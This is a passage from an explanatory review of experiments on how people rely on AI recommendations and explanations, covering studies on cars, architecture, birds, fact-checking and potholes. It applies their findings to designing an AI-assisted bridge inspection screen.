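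For cars where the person was wrong and the AI was right, none of the separate paths was significant. The clearer people found the AI's reasoning, the more often they switched in both directions, but Matschak and colleagues found no sign that this clarity helped people switch in the right cases.

This account of overreliance is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than it appears to from the coefficients. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanation but not the ratings, all of which people gave after the task. Someone may therefore have rated the AI as competent because they had often followed it. A person with a favourable view of the AI would also tend to rate it highly on everything.

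The explanation itself had a small and uncertain effect. The published correlations imply that, over the 12 cars, people with explanations gave up on average about 0.29 more right answers than people without them, and corrected about 0.08 more of their own wrong ones. A rough test of the first difference gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations increased overreliance.

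Bridge inspectors sign their reports and may have to defend them years later, so they are probably less inclined to leave responsibility with the software than people pricing cars online. The effect of apparent competence could carry over to inspection more easily, because an inspector who can't see inside a concrete deck has little to go on except how competent the software seems.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

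Suppose software correctly flags a cracked weld, but its heatmap highlights a rust streak beside the crack. An inspector who notices that the heatmap highlights the wrong spot may dismiss the flag and miss the crack. One who doesn't notice will record the crack correctly, but may learn to look for rust streaks on later welds, even when working without the software.

Spitzer and colleagues tested for both kinds of harm in *Don't Be Fooled*. They asked 160 people recruited through Prolific to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles, Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Of the four groups of 40, one had no AI, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw it with a correct explanation and one saw it with a wrong explanation. The AI's answer was always right. The language model GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation, each no longer than three sentences. Everyone classified six buildings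 alone, then 12 with the help assigned to their group, then six more alone.

Spitzer and colleagues distinguish three ways an explanation can be wrong. It can fail to fit the AI's answer (*coherence*), be false about the object (*factual correctness*) or refer to features that aren't in the picture (*pertinence*). The wrong explanations in their study had only the first two faults. They attributed visible features of the building to the wrong architectural style, so participants couldn't find the mistake by looking harder at the photograph. Participants had to know the styles or click a button for a description of each one.

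The table gives each group's accuracy in the three rounds. The first-round figures are the final scores minus the published gains. The last column gives participants' scores for describing the three styles in writing at the end.

| Group | Alone, before | With assigned help | Alone, after | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
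| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

With the AI's help, people who saw wrong explanations were significantly less accurate than those who saw correct ones (p = 0.021). The AI was always right, so every error in these two groups was underreliance, meaning that someone rejected a right answer. People who saw wrong explanations rejected about 14 percent of the AI's answers, compared with 7.5 percent for those who saw correct ones. But people who saw only the answer rejected 12 percent, and the difference between them and the group with wrong explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.293).

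Spitzer and colleagues' tests don't support their claim that a "misinformation effect" from wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later. The term comes from memory research, where it describes how false information distorts what people recall. Working alone afterwards, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 63.3 percent and people who had seen only answers scored 65.4 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.356). The group with wrong explanations also didn't score significantly lower than the group with correct ones (p = 0.085), and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't support their first hypothesis.

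People don't seem to have learned much from the correct explanations either. The group that saw them finished 7 points ahead of the group that saw only answers, but it had started 7 points ahead, and both groups improved by just under 14 points. Seeing 12 correctly labeled buildings was apparently enough to produce the improvement.

The clearest sign of lasting harm is in the written descriptions. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles significantly less well than people who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed fairly well with two human raters' scores. So people had absorbed some false statements about architecture but were still about as good at recognising the styles. That could matter in an inspection department when a senior engineer trains a junior one, or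 when an inspector has to justify a rating to a colleague who wasn't there.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of skill. With 40 people in each group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is several times the average effect in Haag's meta-analysis. It also lasted only about 15 minutes, whereas an inspector who sees misplaced heatmaps every working day for a year has many more chances both to learn the wrong lesson and to discover that it's wrong.

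Wrong explanations may have made the work harder. People who saw them averaged 33.6 percent on a scale of mental load, compared with 28.8 percent for answers alone and 28.3 percent for answers with correct explanations. Those who worked without AI averaged 35.4 percent. Spitzer and colleagues don't report a test of these differences, but they fit the idea that checking explanations takes effort. Wrong explanations removed most of the reduction in mental load seen with the AI's answers alone, while correct ones added no noticeable load.

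Trust was about the same with correct explanations (48.8 percent) as with wrong ones (47.1 percent), and slightly lower with none (44.7 percent). *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites other studies in which even incorrect explanations increased trust, and some in which nonsensical or poor explanations reduced it.

### When the reason doesn't match the recommendation

Unlike the architecture experiment, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) paired some explanations with wrong recommendations. Its 136 participants, many recruited through birdwatching and conservation groups, each identified 12 birds from photographs. They answered alone, then saw an AI's identification with an explanation and answered again. The AI identified six birds correctly and six incorrectly. In each set of six, three explanations were correct and three were not.

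A "correct" explanation in this experiment is one that matches the AI's answer, even if the answer is wrong. Some participants saw sentences describing the bird, and a sentence counted as incorrect if it contradicted the description of the species the AI had named. The others saw three similar photographs without captions, which counted as incorrect if at least two showed some other species. For example, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler but showed photographs of a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

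Matching explanations made people more likely to adopt the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong (p < 0.001), which raised relative AI reliance (RAIR). They also made people less likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong (p = 0.001), which lowered relative self-reliance (RSR). Mismatched explanations made people more likely to reject the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

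Participants had no better option, because mismatched explanations were equally common whether the AI was right or wrong, so a mismatch gave no information about whether to believe it. In real software, mismatches may be more common when the AI is wrong. In an invented example, an AI judges 100 welds and gets 90 right, and its heatmap misses the feature it names in 9 of the 90 right cases and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Of the 14 recommendations with a mismatched heatmap, 5 are wrong, or 36 percent, compared with 5 of the other 86, or 6 percent. A mismatch would then be a good reason to examine the weld again, but a poor reason to reject the recommendation outright, because reversing all 14 would correct 5 errors and introduce 9.

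An agency could measure this before buying the software. It would need the software's recommendations and explanations for a set of structures whose condition it already knows. It could then count how often the explanation conflicts with the recommendation, separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

Some mismatched explanations in the bird experiment contained the right answer. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but the three photographs it displayed were all of Tennessee warblers. Someone who recognised them had strong evidence that the AI was wrong. Similarly, if software labelled a crack in a beam as harmless shrinkage but retrieved three past cases of shear cracking, an engineer who knew the difference would learn more from the cases than from the label.

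The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer alone, so it can't show whether either type of explanation was better than none. Each person also saw only three birds in each combination, so RAIR and RSR are based on few answers per person.

*Don't Be Fooled*, by Spitzer and colleagues, describes a 2024 paper by Morrison and others that also tested correct and incorrect explanations on bird identification and made the same extension to the same framework for measuring reliance. The two papers very probably report a single experiment, so their results shouldn't be counted twice.

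### Who can tell that a reason is bad?

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues used a short identification test to divide their participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84 percent, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 percent. Experts were better at keeping their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, but the size of their advantage depended on what the AI displayed.

When the AI misidentified a bird and its three photographs didn't match its answer, expert birdwatchers kept their own correct identification 57 percent of the time. When the photographs did match the AI's wrong answer, they kept it only 29 percent of the time (p < 0.001). Non-experts kept their correct answers about equally often in both cases, probably because they couldn't name the birds in the photographs and so couldn't tell whether they matched.

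Expertise let people notice an inconsistent argument for a wrong answer, but didn't protect them from a consistent one. An experienced bridge inspector would probably notice that a heatmap was highlighting a water stain, but could still accept the software's verdict of "sound" on a cracked weld if it came with three convincing photographs of sound welds.

Mismatched photographs also made people more likely to reject a right answer. The share of non-experts who switched to the AI's right answer was 26 percentage points lower when the photographs didn't match, whereas incorrect sentences made a difference of only 3 points. According to one passage in the paper, non-experts did better with incorrect explanations, but this contradicts these figures and is probably a slip. A photograph of an obviously different bird is hard to overlook, but a sentence that gives a warbler the wrong head colour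 can sound fine to someone who doesn't know the species. This fits the finding that lay people benefited even from poor rationales for skin diagnoses when the AI was right.

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues tested 18 hypotheses, so chance could explain one or two of the weaker results. One of the stronger results is that mismatches affected experts' and non-experts' acceptance of right answers differently (p = 0.001). This agrees with the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that incorrect explanations lowered accuracy in bird identification, particularly among non-experts. However, according to that paper, comparing right explanations with wrong ones does not show what happens as explanations become gradually less correct. Most bad heatmaps on a bridge will be partly right, with some of the colour on the crack and some on the stain.

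*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) studied how familiarity affects people's responses to AI explanations. The study had 96 participants and used an AI that classified handwritten digits and justified each answer with example images. Some of the digits were the familiar numerals 0 to 9, and others were numerals in Kannada, a script from southern India. Familiarity changed how long participants took to respond and how correct and helpful they found the explanations, and these effects differed between right and wrong classifications. These results cover response times and opinions, so they don't show whether people made better decisions with familiar or unfamiliar numerals. Still, an inspector with twenty years of experience in concrete but little in steel may respond differently to explanations about steel fatigue than to explanations about concrete.

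Difficulty probably matters too, because it also limits what a person can check. If a crack is wide and clean, the inspector sees it without help and an explanation adds nothing. If the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell a crack from a shadow, the inspector can't judge the heatmap either and can only trust it or ignore it. An explanation should help most in cases of intermediate difficulty, such as a faint line that is easy to miss but easy to recognize once pointed out. In the earlier inequality, d is close to zero for the blurred photograph and much higher for the faint line.

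The primary care physicians fit the difficult end of this range, since the AI's skin diagnoses helped them but the rationales added no further benefit. However, they differed from the lay participants in both training and task, so the comparison can't show that difficulty was the cause. To test this, researchers would have to show the same inspectors clear and degraded photographs of the same cracks, with and without the explanation.

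### What the conditions suggest for inspection

The experiments behind this table used cars, architectural styles, birds, digits and medical images, so everything in the last column is inference.

| Condition | Evidence | Likely bearing on inspection (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is cheaper to check than the task is to redo | Research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, as Spitzer and colleagues summarise it; consistent with the Siemens results | Outlined rust or a marked weld edge should help more than a claim such as "non-structural" |
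| The explanation makes the AI seem competent or responsible | Matschak and colleagues found opposing paths, but they rest on ratings, and the explanation itself had no clear effect | Inspectors may check less, though signing the report could limit the shift in responsibility |
| The recommendation is right but the reason is wrong | In the architecture experiment, more right answers rejected than with correct reasons and poorer written descriptions than with answers alone, but no significant loss of later skill | Some real cracks dismissed; trainees may learn false signs of damage |
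| The explanation doesn't match the recommendation | In the bird experiment, people rejected more advice, both right and wrong | A reason to look again, if mismatches are more common when the software is wrong |
| The inspector knows the subject well | Bird experts noticed mismatched photographs, but consistent ones for a wrong answer often persuaded them | Experience helps against odd explanations and much less against convincing ones |
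| The case is hard to judge | Indirect, from the physicians' results and from Ford and Keane on unfamiliar digits | Most benefit for faint but visible damage, and little for photographs too poor to check |

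## How should an explanation be shown so that people check it?

Even a reason that takes half a minute to check is no use if the inspector doesn't check it. Designers can make checking more likely without changing the reason, by changing what the screen shows, the order in which it appears, and what the inspector has to do before moving on. Researchers have tested several such designs, mostly on tasks very different from bridge inspection. Nearly all of them take extra time or lose some of the benefit of good advice.

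### Judge first, wait, or ask

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the *cognitive forcing function* from medicine. This is a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of deciding, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for each. Two groups saw all this at once, one of them with a note whenever the AI was unsure. Another group had no AI. The other three had a forcing step:

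- They made their own choice, then saw the AI's and could change their answer.
- They saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the two ordinary displays, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the effect may differ from one inspector to another.

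This overall result doesn't show that judging first works by itself. The skin-disease experiment is better evidence on that point, since physicians who made their own diagnosis first depended less on the AI being right. But people may stick to a wrong first answer.

Waiting 30 seconds at each of the 147 test pieces would have added 74 minutes to the Purdue inspectors' work, which took about four hours. Recording a judgement first should take much less time, since the inspector has to look at the weld anyway.

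Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) more recently tested questions instead of a delay. They had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether its draft was ready. Some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. The assumptions question reduced overreliance most, without adding mental load, and combining it with the what-if question did not seem to help further. Yet participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. For a crack that software has graded as harmless, the equivalent of the assumptions question might be "What does this grade assume about the load on the beam?"

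### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested showing people an AI's evidence without its conclusion. People checked whether sentences written by one AI were accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups saw different parts or arrangements of the second AI's output, and a tenth worked unaided. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the second AI was least confident, where its verdict was right only 60.5 percent of the time.

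The most useful display showed the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, people with this display were 79.3 percent accurate, compared with 71.3 percent unaided. When it was wrong, they were 64.0 percent accurate, compared with 61.5 percent unaided, a difference that chance could explain. No other display raised accuracy when the AI was right without some sign of lowering it when the AI was wrong. Three displays significantly lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, and all three showed the verdict with the confidence score, the evidence and reasoning, or all of these. Accuracy in those cases was also lower with the verdict alone, but not significantly.

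When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86 percent accurate, about 7 percentage points better than people who saw only the evidence. An agency whose software is nearly always right might reasonably show all three if the rare errors would do little harm.

Overall, people were modestly more accurate with evidence (73.3 percent) than without it (69.3 percent; p = 0.023). The published 69.3 percent baseline is hard to reconcile with the unaided figures for right and wrong verdicts, which imply an average closer to 67 percent. It is also unclear how much time the evidence took. People with evidence rated about 15 sentences an hour in a follow-up, while people without it rated about 25 in an earlier round. However, the earlier round included many easier sentences.

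The gain also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences (p = 0.647), and a full display with the verdict and confidence score made people less accurate (p = 0.004). Bridge inspectors are practised at their work, so this later round may better predict how they would respond.

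In a bridge inspection, the evidence could be an enlarged view of the suspect concrete beside a photograph from the last inspection. The crack marks in Murata and colleagues' framework are similar, but a mark on a photograph is less neutral than a quotation from a website because it shows that the AI has flagged something.

### Two answers, or several smaller questions

If people tend to accept a single verdict, showing them two might make them compare. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed lay people a language model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The tasks included answering questions about long reading passages, answering specialist science questions and detecting deception. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 percent unaided to 38.3 percent, slightly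 above the model's 37.7 percent.

Most of the improvement came from people adopting right answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right (p = 0.006) and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = 0.213). People also tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. If a screen for diagnosing cracks always listed "shrinkage" above "load", inspectors might treat shrinkage as the AI's verdict. Random order would prevent this bias from always favouring the same cause. No group saw a single answer with its explanation, so the experiment can't show that giving two explained answers is better than giving one.

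Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. People answered the roughly one-fifth of these on which the model was least confident, and the model combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on long reading passages and 10 points on factual searches, but fell by 41.7 points on one set of science questions and did not change on detecting deception. Each figure comes from at most about 30 questions, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

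The model failed on deception. Given a conversation about gardening, it generated questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A screen for inspecting cracks could have the same flaw if its questions cover a crack's width, length and direction but not whether the beam can still carry its load.

People answering the smaller questions did not show the same gap between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The paper says this is because they hadn't seen the AI's answers, but its description of the method says they had. The result therefore doesn't show whether an inspection screen should hide the AI's answer to each smaller question.

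### Revealing a reason in steps

In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) tested whether people use an explanation differently when it appears in stages. Seventy people judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, saw an AI's answer on 20 of them, and judged again. The AI was wrong about 10 of the 25. Its explanation highlighted the words that most influenced its answer, either all at once or three at a time as the person clicked a button. A fourth version added a warning that the AI might fail on satire, ambiguous wording or unfamiliar events.

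| Display | Agreed with AI at the end, AI wrong | Switched to AI's wrong answer | Agreed with AI at the end, AI right | Median time on display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.7% | 32.1% | 91.4% | 2.6 s |
| All highlights at once | 61.4% | 32.9% | 91.0% | 4.0 s |
| Highlights in steps | 58.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 7.8 s |
| Highlights in steps, with warning | 52.1% | 27.1% | 87.6% | 8.8 s |

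The drop from 32.9 to 22.1 percent makes the stepwise display look better than it was. By chance, people seeing the highlights in steps had more often chosen the wrong answer before the AI gave it, so they had fewer opportunities to switch. When they had initially disagreed with the AI, they switched in 31 of 87 cases (36 percent), compared with 46 of 100 when all the highlights appeared at once. Yao calls the statistical evidence for differences between the displays limited. The estimated odds of switching were 29 percent lower with steps, but the 95 percent interval runs from 60 percent lower to 27 percent higher.

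The steps also nearly doubled the time people spent on the display, and an extra 3.8 seconds per weld would add about an hour over 1,000 welds. People might have done just as well by studying the full set of highlights for longer. Because everyone judged first, the experiment can't test whether doing so helped.

The warning reduced final agreement with the AI by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong and by 6.7 points when it was right. Neither change is well established, but together they suggest that the warning made people more sceptical of the AI in general rather than better at spotting its errors. A warning on every photograph could affect inspectors the same way, or they could stop reading it.

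### Warn only when something looks wrong

A warning that appears only when someone is relying on poor advice should be less likely to make people reject good advice. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested this in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, using a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, people chose between automatic inspection and examining the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was 90 percent accurate in good weather but 50 percent once a storm began. An on-screen gauge showed its reliability throughout.

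The gauge had little effect. Without a warning, people inspected manually at 15 percent of checkpoints in good weather and 22 percent in the storm, even though they were much more accurate than the software in the storm. Other groups received a warning if they kept choosing automatic inspection in the storm. A message reading "This choice might not be a good idea" raised manual inspection to 63 percent, significantly more than with no warning. A red triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone had weaker effects, none significantly different from no warning.

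In the storm, people who saw the message were also better at telling damaged road from sound road, with a d′ of 0.92 compared with 0.38 for those without a warning (p = 0.04). Their accuracy was 72 percent compared with 60 percent, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. Okamura and Yamada expected a manual inspection to take 15 seconds and an automatic one 10, so the additional manual inspections would add about two seconds per checkpoint on average.

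The analysis covers 116 of the 194 people who took part, because the other 78 steered off the route and did not inspect enough checkpoints. This left 18 to 29 people in each group, and the comparison could be biased if the displays affected who finished. The researchers also knew exactly when the software was worse than a person, because they had set its accuracy themselves. Bridge inspection software would have to estimate this from signs such as blur, shadow or wet concrete.

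### Should inspectors choose how much to see?

In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) reports that experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation they saw. Analysts and editors in the intelligence agencies counted errors in passages of text while seeing an AI's count. Some could choose between the count alone and a detailed table, while others had no choice. Those who could choose did better whichever format they picked, and were more engaged in the task.

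The table listed fit statistics for six models, and the reader had to find the model with the best fit and use its count. In a sample from a related task, the best-fitting model counted four cars in a satellite image, while the others counted between 6 and 26. This is an odd kind of explanation, because the statistics don't show why a model counted four cars. The AI's counts were random numbers centred on the right answer, so there was no reasoning to explain. People may have done better because having a choice made them try harder.

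The finding supports giving inspectors some control, but the meal and writing experiments suggest that inspectors' preferences are a poor guide to which safeguards they need. An agency could let inspectors choose how much of a written rationale to open, but still require them to record their own grade first.

### One crack, six steps

The table applies these results to the earlier example, in which software attributes a crack on the side of a concrete beam to drying shrinkage and recommends leaving it alone. The order of steps is a proposal, and no experiment described here has tested the whole sequence.

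| Step | What happens on the screen | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Photograph | The inspector sees a close-up, a wide view and the last inspection's picture, all without AI marks | No direct test; the earlier picture is evidence the inspector may not have to hand |
| 2. Inspector's grade | The inspector marks any crack and enters a grade, such as "monitor" | Forcing steps reduced overreliance with meals, and judging first made physicians less dependent on the AI; untested on structures |
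| 3. AI location | The AI's outline of the crack appears, without a grade | Boxes helped six people count cracks on mock walls, and evidence without a verdict helped fact-checkers; untested after an inspector's own grade |
| 4. AI grade | "No action" appears beside the inspector's "monitor", with a warning if the photograph is unreliable | A well-timed message increased checking in simulated pothole inspection; untested on bridges |
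| 5. Reason | "Shrinkage is likely if the crack is old and does not open under traffic" | A question about assumptions helped people review writing plans, and revealing a reason in steps gave inconclusive results; untested on structures |
| 6. Measurement | The inspector enters the crack's width and whether it moves as a truck crosses, then confirms or changes the grade | Letting people refine the software's crack labels worked best in a headset trial on concrete; requiring a measurement before the final grade is untested |

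Step 2 has to include the photographs in which the AI found nothing. If inspectors were asked for a grade only when the AI had flagged a crack, the request would reveal the AI's answer, and nothing would prompt them to search the other photographs. Recording a judgement for 1,000 welds would take 83 minutes, assuming five seconds per entry. That is a significant amount of time, but it means inspectors independently search the welds where the AI may have missed a crack.

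In step 3, an inspector who overlooked the crack can correct the miss before seeing the software's severity rating. An inspector who marked a crack that the AI left out should keep that mark, and shouldn't have to justify it more than a crack the AI had found.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is the riskiest, because the fact-checkers relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and reasoning together. A simpler version of the screen would stop after showing the crack's location, and the inspector would grade and measure the crack without the AI's opinion. The agency would lose some of the benefit of correct AI grades, just as the fact-checkers lost some of the benefit of correct verdicts when they weren't shown them. A trial could compare both versions with a third that shows the AI's grade without its reasoning.

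The screen should also hide the AI's estimate of the crack's width until the inspector has entered a reading. An inspector who has seen "0.2 mm" may choose the line closest to that figure on the crack-width card, and the measurement would then not be an independent check. If the inspector is reviewing photographs in an office, step 6 should create a task to measure the crack at the next site visit and leave the grade provisional until that is done.

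Not every crack needs all six steps. An agency could require the measurement when the inspector and the AI disagree, or when the inspector wants to lower a grade after seeing the AI's grade. In this example, the inspector would have to measure the crack before changing the grade from "monitor" to "no action".
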